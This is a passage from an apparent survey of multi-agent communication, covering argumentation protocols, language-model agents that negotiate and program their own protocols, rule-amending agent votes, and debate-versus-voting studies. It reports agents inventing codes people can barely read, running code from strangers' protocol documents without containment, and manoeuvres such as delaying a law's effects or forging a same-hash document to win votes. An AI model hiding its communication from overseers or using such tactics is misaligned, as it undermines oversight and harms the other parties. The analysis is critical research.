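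The objection that someone wrote the code is correct, but it applies to any program. Carabelea, Boissier and Florea observe in *Autonomy in multi-agent systems* that there is no agreed definition of autonomy. On at least one account, a programmed agent can be autonomous. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, treat an agent's autonomy as the set of algorithms it can perform, so an agent with more ways to proceed is more autonomous, whoever supplied them.

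Agents under a fixed protocol also need code of this kind. Black and Hunter, in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, point out that existing inquiry systems provide only a protocol that defines the legal next moves. The agent's strategy has to pick one. Vreeswijk's agenda is also part of the strategy, since the agent's owner can change it without asking anybody. If the dealer raised its agent's threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, the agent would ask fewer questions without breaking any rule. The sequence of messages isn't written down anywhere, because it depends on what each agent believes when it reaches the top of its queue.

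The objection is stronger against the experiments than against the idea. One programmer wrote all of Vreeswijk's agents, and all of them answered honestly, believed each other and avoided repeating points already made. A rule that every participant follows works much like a protocol, and the explanation of why the discussions ended depends on such shared rules. In an open system, the dealer could write its agent differently, and the office would have no way to find out. The agents in the model can't reconsider these habits, although Vreeswijk had studied disputes about the rules of a dispute in a 2000 paper.

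Free agents also need to share at least a message format and an understanding of what counts as an answer. Tang and Parsons, in *A dialogue mechanism for public argumentation using conversation policies*, try to keep this shared part small. They object that in earlier systems the protocol was "hard-wired into the agents", which made it difficult to change one without the other. In their design, a "backbone" protocol records the agents' arguments and the attacks between them, and checks that each is valid. Other policies, some public and some private, determine which arguments an agent produces. Any agent can pause the discussion to ask whether a claim currently stands. Each agent then applies the same test to its own identical copy of the record, so they all reach the same answer.

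This would have helped the reader who thanked both chemists. If someone had recorded that the two theories attack each other, the shared test would have shown that neither was established. But Tang and Parsons require the agents to agree on the test before they start. They use the grounded standard, and under that standard the office would lose the dispute over the two call logs no matter how freely the agents argued.

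## Language-model agents that write their own protocols

Tang and Parsons left most of a dialogue to the agents, but the agents first had to agree on a shared test. For agents of that generation, a programmer had to write the agreement. Agents built on language models can write such agreements themselves. They can discuss a protocol in plain English, record it in a document and program their own side of it. The current approach starts with Agora, a meta-protocol that Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) presented in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. Agora fixes how agents name, share and refer to protocols, and lets the agents decide what the protocols contain.

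### Versatile, efficient or portable

Marro and colleagues want communication between agents to be versatile (covering many subjects), efficient (costing little per message) and portable (taking programmers little work to support). They argue that no single format offers all three, and call this the Agent Communication Trilemma. The Open Banking standard uses a few well-known concepts that any developer can implement, but agents can use it only for banking data. Documents for the Semantic Web, a project to make web content readable by machines, can describe almost anything, but a developer has to program an agent to handle each vocabulary. Plain English covers every subject without extra programming, but a language model has to process each message, which is expensive, and it may misread an ambiguous one.

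The argument for the trilemma relies on examples like these, not a proof. Agora addresses the trilemma by using each format where its weakness matters least. Agents use standard protocols with human-written code for the most frequent exchanges and English for the rarest. For those in between, they use structured data (messages with fixed, named fields). A model can read these messages at first, and a program written by the model can process them later.

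The saving therefore depends on how often the same kind of exchange recurs. The dealer's agent might get hundreds of requests a day for a delivery date, which a program could handle. An argument over two contradictory call logs may happen only once, so under Agora it would stay in English.

### From first contact to routine

In the first demonstration, one agent manages bookings for guided tours of London and needs weather forecasts from another.

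1. The tour agent asks in English for the forecast for 27 September 2024. The weather agent searches its database and replies in English that it will rain.
2. As the cost of such exchanges adds up, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol. It finds none and proposes one, with a date and a place in the request and the temperature, precipitation and weather condition in the reply. The weather agent adds the units and limits the condition to "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". The tour agent accepts.
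3. The agents record the result in a protocol document, a plain text that contains everything another agent needs to support the protocol. Its name is a hash, a short code that a program computes from the text. Changing even a comma changes the hash, so agents need no central registry to assign names.
4. The tour agent now sends structured data with the hash and an address for the document. An agent that doesn't know the hash can download the document, check that the text matches, and either use the protocol or reply "rejected".
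5. Each agent has its model write a routine, a short program that handles its side of the exchange. After that, neither needs a model to ask for or supply a forecast.

Agora's agents go back to English when a routine fails in a way that the protocol document doesn't cover. The status "failure" is only for these problems. If the document says how to handle an error, the reply has the status "success" and contains the error message. The weather document covers no errors, so a request for a town missing from the database could send the agents back to English. The published exchange includes no failed routine, so it doesn't show how well the agents would recover.

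Negotiating the document and writing the routines cost $0.043, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. Agora therefore becomes cheaper at the third exchange. This was an easy case, since the agents needed only three messages to agree on the format.

### A hundred agents

For the second demonstration, Marro and colleagues had 85 assistant agents send 1,000 requests to 15 servers, which offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three exchanges of the same type with a server, and negotiated a new one after five. A server asked to negotiate after ten exchanges in English, counted across all agents. Protocol documents circulated through three databases, so agents could also use those that others had negotiated.

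The network cost $7.67 to run with Agora, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only English. Of Agora's cost, 54% still went to messages in English, 22% to checking whether existing protocols were suitable, 17% to writing routines, and only 6% to negotiation.

Marro and colleagues describe networks like this as self-organising, meaning that nobody designed the overall workflow. When an assistant orders food, the restaurant's agent asks a delivery agent for a driver, and the delivery agent asks a traffic agent about the roads. Each agent knows only the protocols it uses with its immediate contacts. As documents spread, the agents came to use the same protocols for the same tasks. But the experimenters had linked the agents by hand and chosen the thresholds that triggered negotiation. The agents contributed the message formats and the code, which is less than "self-organising" suggests.

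Every task took a single round, and no agent gained from another's loss. For example, the restaurant's agent had no reason to dispute the driver's bill. The demonstrations therefore can't show whether a negotiated protocol favours the agent that drafted it, or whether agents keep to a protocol that has begun to cost them money. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a review, describes proposals like Agora as at a very early stage and possibly not widely acceptable.

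### A refund form is not a refund rule

Suppose the buyer's and seller's agents use Agora to negotiate a document for late-delivery claims. A request gives the order number, due date, delivery date and percentage claimed, and the reply is either "accepted" or "refused". The agents could probably agree on this quickly, because it would save both firms money. But as with the five-locution protocol, the seller's agent could refuse every claim without breaking a rule, and Agora would give each refusal the status "success".

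To settle the dispute, the agents would need another rule, such as that 10% is due when a delivery is more than five days late, or that a named arbitrator decides when call logs conflict. Agora lets agents put such a rule in a protocol document, but they may not both want to. A shared format can benefit both sides, but a refund rule takes money from one and gives it to the other. Once the chairs have arrived late, the dealer's agent can tell which rules would cost it €200, so the agents would do better to agree on the rule before the order, as with an arbitration clause.

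### Building the same protocol from one description

Even an agreed format is of little use if the agents implement it differently. ANP has the two sides test and debug their code together, but the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) acknowledges that negotiating a protocol for each communication would be enormously expensive. Emilov's TU Delft bachelor's thesis, *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), relies on tests sent with the protocol document. It presents DelftClaw, a channel for agents that run on their owners' machines and contact each other directly.

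Emilov lists five properties that such a channel needs and looks for them in A2A, ACP, Agora, ANP and two secure-messaging protocols, MLS (Messaging Layer Security) and DIDComm v2.

| Property | What it requires | Which of the six provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | The document contains examples for testing the code | Agora partly, because its examples are optional |
| Containment | The channel limits what the code can do before it runs | None |
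| Admission without a custodian | Any member can work out who belongs and what the group holds, without trusting one party to keep the records | None fully, MLS partly |
| Contact without a broker | Two agents can connect without a third party | All except MLS, but only partly |
| Naming by content | The document's name comes from its text, and agents can fetch it over the channel itself | Agora fully, ANP partly |

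Emilov did the scoring alone and designed DelftClaw to have these five properties, so it isn't surprising that none of the others has them all. The first two properties also matter only when agents turn documents into code, and of the others, only Agora and ANP have agents do this. Their lack of containment is a serious gap, because an agent may run code generated from a stranger's document and neither protocol specifies how to restrict that code.

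A DelftClaw agent first checks that the protocol document has the required sections, then computes the document's name. The agent's model then writes code for the protocol in a restricted language with no access to files, the network or other processes. The agent adopts the protocol only if the code passes every worked example in the document, and otherwise returns to plain messages. Emilov did not test whether hostile code could escape the restrictions.

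Agora and the DelftClaw prototype both compute document names with SHA-1, and Emilov warns that it is now feasible to produce two texts with the same SHA-1 hash. An agent that drafted a document could in principle prepare a second version with the same name and later claim that both sides had accepted that version. A stronger hash such as SHA-256 would fix this.

To test how faithfully models follow a description, Emilov wrote documents for four protocols: a simple echo, a content protocol, a payment exchange and a file transfer. Three Claude models each programmed every protocol 30 times, producing 360 programs. All the programs passed the worked examples. They also all reproduced the documented behaviour of Emilov's hand-written versions in further tests, some of which used inputs at the limits of what the protocol allows. The result is impressive, but Emilov also wrote the further tests.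 The programs often stored their records differently, which doesn't affect the messages but could matter if two agents later had to compare their records in a dispute.

In a harder test, the models also wrote the documents, either from scratch or by extending a basic protocol. The model that wrote each document programmed it twice, and a different model programmed it once. Between 84% and 89% of these programs passed their own examples. Emilov then measured how often two programs for the same document behaved alike.

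| Protocol | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 79% | 24% |

The last row is worrying for an open system, because the office and the dealer may well use different models. All three models tested here came from one company, and models from different companies might diverge more. Each document also came from a single call to one model, so no agent had to persuade another to accept a change. The test therefore measures how well models can share a protocol that one of them has written, not whether two agents can agree on what it should contain.

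### Agreeing on a code, then failing to agree on a deal

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents a strong reason to agree on a code. One agent sees the symptoms of an imaginary alien, and the other has the instructions for treating it. The experimenters ran 120 games of 15 rounds with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. They limited the agents to either 150 or 2,000 characters a round, and let half of the pairs discuss their performance between rounds without counting the discussion toward the limit.

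With a 2,000-character limit, the pairs stayed in English and succeeded in about 92% of rounds. With a 150-character limit, pairs that could hold discussions often switched to codes. For one pair, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Most games at this limit still went badly, but pairs that could not discuss a code did even worse. Two weaker models failed to invent codes under the same pressure, though one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, could partly learn a code that Sonnet agents had developed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues think most people would struggle to read the successful codes.

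Both agents wanted the alien to live, so a code that helped one also helped the other. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, Lee (2026) instead had a buyer and a seller bargain over five contract terms, including price and length. Lee checked all 1,440 possible deals to see whether any was acceptable to both sides. In one condition, the agents could first negotiate a compressed notation and then bargain in it.

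The main pair of models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 dialogues but made a deal in only nine. Of the rest, 106 ended in deadlock and 20 ran out of turns. Deadlock was the right result in a third of the dialogues, where no acceptable deal existed. But 70 of the 90 dialogues in which a deal was possible also ended in deadlock.

The task seems to have been too hard for the models, which were small and which Lee had run with their reasoning mode switched off. They made one deal in 118 dialogues when they bargained only in English, so the notation probably isn't the main reason for the low number of deals. The experiment does show that agents can agree on a notation and still fail at almost everything they need it for.

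Lee's agents also saved much less than Agora's, because they still needed a model to read every compressed message, whereas Agora's routines replace the model. Dialogues with a negotiated notation cost 52% as much as those in English, but mainly because they ended sooner, after an average of 10.8 turns instead of 17.6. Lee estimates that the negotiation would recover its cost only after 20 to 70 turns.

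The format can cause conflict because models divide text into billing units in different ways and charge different prices. The same notation may be cheap for one side and expensive for the other. With Claude Haiku and Qwen Flash, one side paid about 20% less than in English and the other saved nothing. When Lee assumed a 90% chance that the provider could reuse earlier text at a discount, the first side saved about a third and the second paid 7% more. One firm could therefore have a reason to reject a refund form that looks neutral.

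### Laws about fishing, but not about voting

In these experiments, the agents agree only on the form of messages. None shows agents with opposing interests agreeing on how to decide a dispute. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closer, because its agents write binding rules about who gets what.

Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round. They can propose laws, written as short Python programs, that change catch limits, penalties, savings, the common treasury or membership of the group. A checker tests each proposal, and a majority vote makes it binding. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75.0% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could not, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected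 for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five, the figures were 2.5% for groups that could make laws and 0% for groups that could not.

Rehm also asked models to vote on the same expulsion law under different conditions. They approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the agent the law would immediately remove, but 55% of the time when the removal was delayed and the preview showed no effect. An agent might therefore get a harmful rule accepted by delaying its consequences, even if other agents could read the code.

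The agents could rewrite the fishing rules but not the voting rule. In a separate test, Rehm replaced majority voting with a rule that let one agent pass laws alone. Under severe scarcity, 15.0% of these groups survived without starvation, compared with 2.5% under majority voting, a difference that could be due to chance.

In other experiments, agents have even less say over the rules they follow, which are external protocols written by a model. In *Law in Silico* (2025), agents can bring lawsuits, but a separate legislature, also run by a language model, revises the law. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026), a model spends 200 rounds improving protocols for ten other agents to use.

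*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) was inspired by Nomic, a game in which the players amend the rules as they play. Its agents proposed rules for legal dilemmas about AI, argued for them and voted, but could not amend the voting procedure, which had no way to break ties. In groups of ten different models, 30 of 120 rounds ended without a winner.

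## Rules that agents may select or amend

Under an amendable protocol, the agents in *NomicLaw* could have added a tie-break to their voting procedure and continued. Between 2000 and 2010, computer scientists designed several ways for agents to choose or change their rules. The most restrictive lets agents pick one of several finished protocols. Others let them change the parts of a protocol that the designer has marked as amendable. The least restrictive lets a single agent add new steps to a conversation that has already begun.

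### Picking a protocol from a list

Programmers usually decide in advance which protocol an agent will use for a job. Quenum and Aknine, in *Enabling Agents to Dynamically Select Protocols for Interactions*, object that this can cost the agent a better result. An agent with instructions to send its request to one known specialist will never find out that another agent would have done the job better, as it might have by inviting bids. Their method lets the agent choose when the job comes up. It works out which of its protocols suit the job and which agents could take part in each, and then approaches them:

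1. The agent with the job sends a call for collaboration that describes a protocol.
2. The other agent replies either that it can't take part or that it is ready, with a list of the roles it would play, in order of preference. The list may include roles from other compatible protocols.
3. The first agent assigns one of these roles or stops the selection.

In their example, an agent looking for a document has two suitable protocols and seven possible partners. Five partners can use the protocol for solving a problem in stages, and four can use the one for answering a simple request. The agent first tries the protocol that more partners can use, but it will accept either one as soon as a partner offers a suitable role. If no partner does, the task remains undone.

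This works for a document search because neither side has much to lose from the choice of protocol. In a dispute, the choice may decide who wins. If a marketplace offered both the credulous and the grounded game for the two contradictory call logs, each agent would have reason to say it could play only the game it expected to win, and the selection would stop there. Quenum and Aknine assume that agents who jointly select a protocol trust each other and don't mind revealing their preferences.

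For agents without that trust, they propose a second method. The first agent picks a protocol by itself and sends the opening message, and the receiver picks any role that starts with such a message. The two may then be following different protocols, so each checks whether incoming messages have the expected form and content. If something goes wrong, a receiver with several candidate roles can try another, but one with a single role can't recover. These checks also can't catch a disagreement about silence, for example if the buyer's agent is following a protocol that treats no reply as consent and the seller's agent is following one that treats it as refusal.

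In *Norm Emergency through Argumentation*, Heras, Criado and colleagues (2009) let agents argue about sets of norms before one of them chooses a set for a virtual organisation, a group of agents that work together under common rules. An agent with a coordination problem asks several "normative assistants", which store the norms that solved earlier problems, to recommend a set. It can ask an assistant for its reasons, question its expertise, or point out that another assistant with at least as much expertise recommends a different set. The assistants never talk to each other directly. The agent that asked can choose a set at any time, and if time runs out, the set it has provisionally accepted stands.

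These arguments rely heavily on past ratings. The agent rates each recommendation it accepts as useful (1), useless (0) or inappropriate (−1), and its confidence in an assistant is the average of that assistant's ratings. An assistant with three useful recommendations and one inappropriate one would score (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. If the agent then prefers the advice of a rival that scores 0.8, the first assistant can rebut this by showing that its own confidence in the rival is below 0.5. An assistant can also defend its norms by listing similarities between the present problem and earlier ones, but attacks can challenge only the advisers, not the fairness or workability of the norms themselves.

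Heras and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and leave the decision to the agent that asked. That seems acceptable when everyone in the organisation shares a goal. But if the dealer's agent asked for new refund rules, the office would have to accept a choice it had no part in.

### Points of order

In 2000, Vreeswijk looked for a way to let the parties to a dispute change their rules of procedure, though his 2005 agents had no such rules. Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, traces the idea to the observations that different situations call for different protocols, such as a quick and shallow one when time is short, and that people in dispute-resolution meetings regularly raise points of order to steer the procedure.

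Vreeswijk's version of a point of order is the partial protocol specification, a piece of the protocol's definition that a party can propose during the dispute. The other party can contest it like any other claim, and it becomes part of the protocol if its proponent defends it successfully. In the chair dispute, the seller's agent might propose a limit of three challenges each. If the buyer's agent asked why, the seller's agent could answer that the dealer has three hundred other complaints to answer. The buyer's agent could reply that three challenges are too few when the dealer holds all the delivery records. They would return to the refund only after settling the limit.

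A rule change can undermine itself. Suppose two agents follow the rule that a claim stands once the other side has run out of arguments against it. The buyer's agent proposes a new rule, that a claim stands only if both sides accept it. The seller's agent objects but eventually runs out of arguments. The new rule now stands under the old rule, but not under its own terms, because the seller's agent never accepted it. If it therefore falls, the old rule is back in force and the new rule stands again. A designer can break the circle by stating that a new rule applies only to claims made after its adoption.

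Puzzles of this kind are familiar from the philosopher Peter Suber's game Nomic, which Vreeswijk had tried to formalise in 1995.

Vreeswijk allowed only one level of debate above the dispute. *Dynamic Argument Systems* (Brewka, 2001) lets participants start a debate about the rules of order at any point, then debate the rules of that debate, and so on without limit. The executable version of Rescher's disputation omits this part of Brewka's work. More levels let agents repair a bad procedure for changing procedures, but a seller's agent could also use them to delay a refund indefinitely by starting one procedural debate after another.

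### Three levels of rules

Artikis builds on Brewka but sets a highest level for the stack of debates. In his example, several agents share one resource, such as a processor, and a chair decides who may use it next. The core rules never change. The other rules have settings, which he calls degrees of freedom, that the agents can alter while the system is running.

| Degree of freedom | Possible settings |
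|---|---|
| Who comes next | First come, first served; a random draw; priority for one type of use; priority for agents without a sanction |
| How many times in a row the same agent may have the resource | 3, 6 or 9 |
| What the agent may use it for | Anything; only what it asked for |

The settings combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 complete sets of rules. Artikis excludes the three that give priority to one type of use but let the agent use the resource for anything, because an agent could get priority by naming the favoured use and then use the resource for something else. The designer knows all 24 sets in advance and can test each of them with the Causal Calculator before the system starts, which would be impossible if agents could write any rule.

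Agents share the resource at level 0. They can change the three settings above by a vote at level 1. The majority required for that vote is level 1's only degree of freedom, and a vote at level 2 can change it. Level 2 has no degrees of freedom, so its majority is fixed.

One agent proposes a change and another has to second it. If no agent objects, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, the two sides argue about the proposal, and then the agents vote. Agents under a sanction can't vote.

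The rule about objections saves time, but it makes silence count as consent, much as in Rescher's disputation. Two agents can change the rules if the others don't respond. On a marketplace, a buyer's agent that was offline for an hour might come back to find the refund period changed without a vote. A notice period would reduce this risk but slow down changes.

### How far a single change may go

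Artikis wanted the rules to change gradually, so he measures how different a proposed set is from the current one. The designer gives each setting a number and picks a formula for the distance. His experiments use a weighted Manhattan distance:

distance(p, q) = w₁|p₁ − q₁| + w₂|p₂ − q₂| + … + wₙ|pₙ − qₙ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the numbers for setting i in the two sets of rules, and wᵢ is the weight of that setting.

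For example, suppose a marketplace's rule can make a refund due after a delay of 5, 10 or 20 days (numbered 0, 1 and 2) and set the amount at 10% or 5% of the price (numbered 0 and 1). The delay has a weight of 1 and the amount a weight of 2. The present rule is a 10% refund after 5 days.

| Proposed rule | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% after 10 days | 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 | 1 |
| 10% after 20 days | 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 | 2 |
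| 5% after 5 days | 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 | 2 |
| 5% after 20 days | 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 | 4 |

If the limit is 2, an agent may propose any of these except the last. But the distance is always measured from the current rules, so the agents can reach the last one in two permitted steps, first moving to 20 days and then to 5%. The limit slows a determined group but doesn't stop it. Measuring from the original rules would cap the total change, but then the agents could not adapt if conditions changed permanently.

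With a limit of 1, the agents could lengthen the delay one step at a time but would never be permitted to change the amount, because the smallest change to it has a distance of 2. Artikis warns that badly chosen limits can leave agents with no permitted move from most sets of rules, and he recommends checking for this with the Causal Calculator. The numbers and weights are also matters of judgement, so whoever sets them decides which reforms count as small.

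A second test is whether a change would benefit the system as a whole, for example by reducing the average time agents wait. An agent may propose a new set of rules only if the expected benefit of that set reaches a minimum or exceeds that of the current set. If the current rules fall below the minimum, agents have a duty to propose permitted changes. This test is easier to apply to a processor than to a refund dispute, where the dealer and the office would probably disagree about what counts as a benefit. If a marketplace measured benefit only by the speed of settlement, refusing every claim immediately would count as beneficial.

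Both tests determine whether an agent may propose a change, not whether it has the power to do so. A forbidden proposal is still valid, like the marriage the priest performed without the required promise. The agent receives a sanction, but if its proposal passes, the rules change.

### How a minority view became the rule

Artikis traces a run with a chair and six voting agents. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 have asked for the processor, in that order, and the rule is first come, first served. Agents 3 and 5 would prefer a random draw, which might give them the processor sooner. Changing the rule requires a three-quarters majority at level 1.

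The agents start at level 2, where agent 3 proposes that level 1 should decide by simple majority. Level 2 also requires three-quarters, and the proposal passes by five votes to one. Agent 5 then proposes the random draw. The draw is worse for the system than the current rule and falls below the minimum, so agent 5 has no permission to propose it. It is sanctioned and loses its vote. Three of the remaining five agents vote for the draw, and this 60% is enough under the new simple majority but would have failed under the old three-quarters rule. The chair then gives the processor to agent 3.

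Strangely, agent 2 voted for the lower majority, then objected to agent 5's proposal for a draw and voted against it. Agent 2 was second in the queue and had nothing to gain from a draw. If it had voted against the lower majority, only four of the six agents (67%) would have supported the change, and the three-quarters rule would have survived. Artikis made up the votes to illustrate the procedure, so they aren't evidence of how real agents behave. But it is easy to imagine an agent making this mistake, because a change to a voting rule contains no reference to the queue.

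The run also shows that the test of benefit achieves little. It correctly identified the draw as a change for the worse, but the supporters lost only one vote as a result and had enough without it to pass the change.

### Four votes out of seven

Such a manoeuvre is even easier when the top level requires a smaller majority. Suppose a marketplace has seven voting agents, four for dealers and three for buyers. A refund is due when a delivery is more than five days late, and the dealers' agents want to raise the threshold to twenty days. Changing the refund rule takes a two-thirds majority, or five votes. Changing that majority requirement is a level 2 decision that takes only a simple majority of four, so the dealers' agents can do it alone.

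1. The dealers' agents propose twenty days at level 1. They get four votes and lose.
2. They propose at level 2 that level 1 should decide by simple majority. They get four votes and win.
3. They propose twenty days again. They get the same four votes, and this time they win.

No agent changed its mind or broke a rule. The two-thirds requirement protected the buyers only until the dealers' agents thought of bypassing it.

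With three levels, we can calculate how many votes a group needs if its members always vote together. Let q₁ be the number required at level 1, q₂ the number required at level 2, and m the lowest number to which a level 2 vote can reduce q₁. The group needs

min{ q₁, max{ q₂, m } }

votes. In the example, this is min{5, max{4, 4}} = 4. The designer can restore the protection by requiring five votes at level 2 as well, which gives min{5, max{5, 4}} = 5. Alternatively, level 2 can keep its simple majority if the lowest available setting for level 1 is two-thirds, since min{5, max{4, 5}} is also 5. A rule is therefore only as safe as the procedure for changing its protection.

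The formula assumes that the voters and their opinions stay the same, but both can change. In Artikis's run, both levels required three-quarters of the votes, but agent 2 voted with one side and then with the other. If one of the three buyers' agents lost its vote because of a sanction, the dealers' agents would have four of the six remaining votes, exactly the two-thirds they need to change the refund rule at the first attempt. A marketplace that takes votes away from offenders therefore has to protect its definition of an offence at least as well as its refund rule.

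Other safeguards limit which proposals count. Artikis makes agents powerless to propose the three inconsistent sets of rules, and a designer could treat the distance limit the same way, so a proposal beyond it would have no effect. He also mentions limits on how often the rules may change and on how many changes one agent may propose. None of these limits would have helped agent 2, which needed to see where the first vote was leading. A planning query could have shown this by searching for a sequence of votes that ends with a random draw.

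Delaying a new majority requirement would give agents time to run such a search, but it could also make them less careful. In Rehm's experiment with fishing laws, the models approved an expulsion law far more often when its effects were delayed and did not appear in the preview.

Strong protection can also preserve bad rules. If changing a top-level rule requires unanimity, any agent that benefits from a bad one can keep it in place. Buyers might want that protection for the refund rule, but not for a voting rule that fails to produce a winner. It would make sense to protect the parties' basic entitlements more strictly than the mechanics of the procedure, but the two overlap, since a procedural rule such as the ban on repetition can decide who wins.

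### Changes in the middle of a dispute

The office's chairs arrive on 9 June, eight days late, and its agent claims a refund. On 12 June the dealers' agents raise the threshold for refunds to twenty days. Whether the claim is still valid depends on whether switching off the old rule also removes the effects it has already had. Artikis notes that the designer can specify this, and Guido Governatori and colleagues had earlier worked out logics for both possibilities.

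For refunds, keeping the old effects seems better. Otherwise, a party about to lose could try to change the rule first, and nobody could rely on a rule when placing an order. A procedural change, such as a longer time limit, could apply immediately if both sides would benefit.

New rules may also reach different parts of a system at different times. Constantin Serban and Naftaly Minsky studied this problem for law-governed interaction. During what they called a convergence period, some controllers apply the new version and others the old one. The buyer's controller might allow a fourth challenge while the seller's blocks it, each correctly applying its own copy of the law. If every message named the version it followed, as messages in Agora do, the agents would at least notice the mismatch.

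### New paths that nobody voted on

Voting is slow, and it only lets agents choose among settings the designer has already thought of. *On the Mutability of Protocols* (McGinnis, 2006) lets an agent extend a conversation on its own. McGinnis wanted to combine what he calls the top-down and bottom-up approaches to agent communication, which correspond roughly to prescriptive and emergent policies. The top-down approach makes conversations reliable but limits what agents can explore. The bottom-up approach gives agents the most autonomy, but the risk of disorder grows with the number of agents and the complexity of their conversations.

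McGinnis's agents start from a common protocol and can send each other the protocol itself, so each agent can read which replies are available. During a conversation, an agent can add a new path to the protocol to pursue an opportunity the designer did not foresee. If the manufacturer recalled the chairs halfway through the refund dispute, the seller's agent could add an *offer replacement* message, with *accept* and *decline* as the replies and a way back to the original request, without needing a seconder or a vote. The buyer's agent would receive the new path as part of the protocol, so it could answer the offer.

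McGinnis looked for a model of communication that would keep such additions sensible. He found FIPA ACL unsuitable. Dialogue games worked better because an agent can insert a whole game whose rules already fit together. For example, two agents exchanging information could insert a persuasion game when they found that they disagreed, then resume the exchange where they left off.

The method worked, but it was often difficult to reconstruct how the agents had arrived at their final protocol. McGinnis therefore developed a second method, which builds a protocol from a small set of transformations and fully records each step. He began with twenty-four possible transformations and reduced them in three rounds. The second method can express the same dialogues as the first. In a dispute, the record is probably worth the extra work, since an arbitrator would need to know which agent had added which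 path.

McGinnis left trust and permission for further work, and both matter a great deal when the agents are opponents. The *offer replacement* path is harmless because the buyer's agent can decline and carry on with its claim. The seller's agent might instead add a harmful path, on which the claim lapses unless the buyer's agent replies within ten seconds. A workable rule might require the other agent's consent to a new path unless that agent can ignore it and be no worse off. Checking this would be fairly easy for paths written in a formal language, but harder for paths that a language model had described in plain English, where a condition such as "if we hear nothing further" can be easy to miss in the middle of a friendly offer.

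## Do agents reach their goals better under fixed or free procedures?

An agent that can add new paths to a conversation, as McGinnis's agents can, has more ways to pursue its goal than an agent under a fixed protocol. Only experiments can show whether it reaches the goal more often, and the answer depends on the goal. The chair dispute involves at least three goals. Both principals may want the correct answer to a question of fact, such as whether the office agreed to 9 June. Each principal also wants the €200. The two firms together do best if they settle quickly and keep trading.

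These goals can conflict. If the office finds a note showing that it did agree to 9 June, its agent can protect the €200 by not mentioning the note, but this makes the correct answer harder to find.

Researchers have studied how well agents reach correct answers much more than the other two goals, and they have mostly compared one fixed procedure with another. Few have compared agents that follow given rules with agents that make their own, so most of the evidence is indirect.

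### Deciding by vote or by consensus

In a multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can measure how often the group finds it. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) changed only the rule for reaching a decision. Three agents, each with a different expert persona, discussed a question for up to five rounds. Under the consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted, with another round of talk after a tie.

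The agents ran on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, a family of models from 2024. The baseline was a single copy of the model reasoning step by step.

| Test | Small: alone | Small: voting | Small: consensus | Large: alone | Large: voting | Large: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
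| GPQA (expert science questions) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

With the small model, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on the three tests that mainly require reasoning. Consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on the three that mainly require knowledge. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend voting for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks.

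The large model's results cast doubt on this advice. With the small model, two-thirds of voting's lead came from the murder mysteries, where that model failed to follow the prompt both alone and under the consensus rules. The large model did follow it, and voting went from 26.4 points ahead on that test to 1.3 points behind. Voting's average lead over the three reasoning tests fell to 4.4 points, nearly all of it from reading comprehension. Consensus's lead on knowledge fell to 0.7 points. On four of the six tests, one large model working alone beat the averages for both voting and consensus.

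Using a bad voting rule affected results more than choosing between good ones. Kaesberg and colleagues left approval voting, in which each agent may approve any number of answers, out of the voting averages because it so often failed to produce a decision. Agents often approved several answers, which led to ties. With the small model, 59% of the MMLU discussions ended without an agreed answer, and the first agent's answer then stood by default. On reading comprehension, the large model scored 24.3 under approval voting and 69.5 with one vote per agent. In a marketplace that used such a rule, the first agent to speak would often decide the dispute.

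The experimenters imposed all of these rules, so the study is only indirect evidence on whether fixed or free procedures work better. The consensus rules leave slightly more to the agents, since the discussion ends when they agree. Consensus groups averaged 1.42 rounds and voting groups 3.38, partly because the voting groups could not vote before the third round.

### Why a vote can do as well as a discussion

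Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked in *Debate or Vote* whether the discussion adds anything. They had five agents answer questions from seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and the labelling of good and bad AI responses. In one condition, the agents voted on their first answers without seeing each other's. In the others, they debated for two, three or five rounds before voting.

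| Procedure | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
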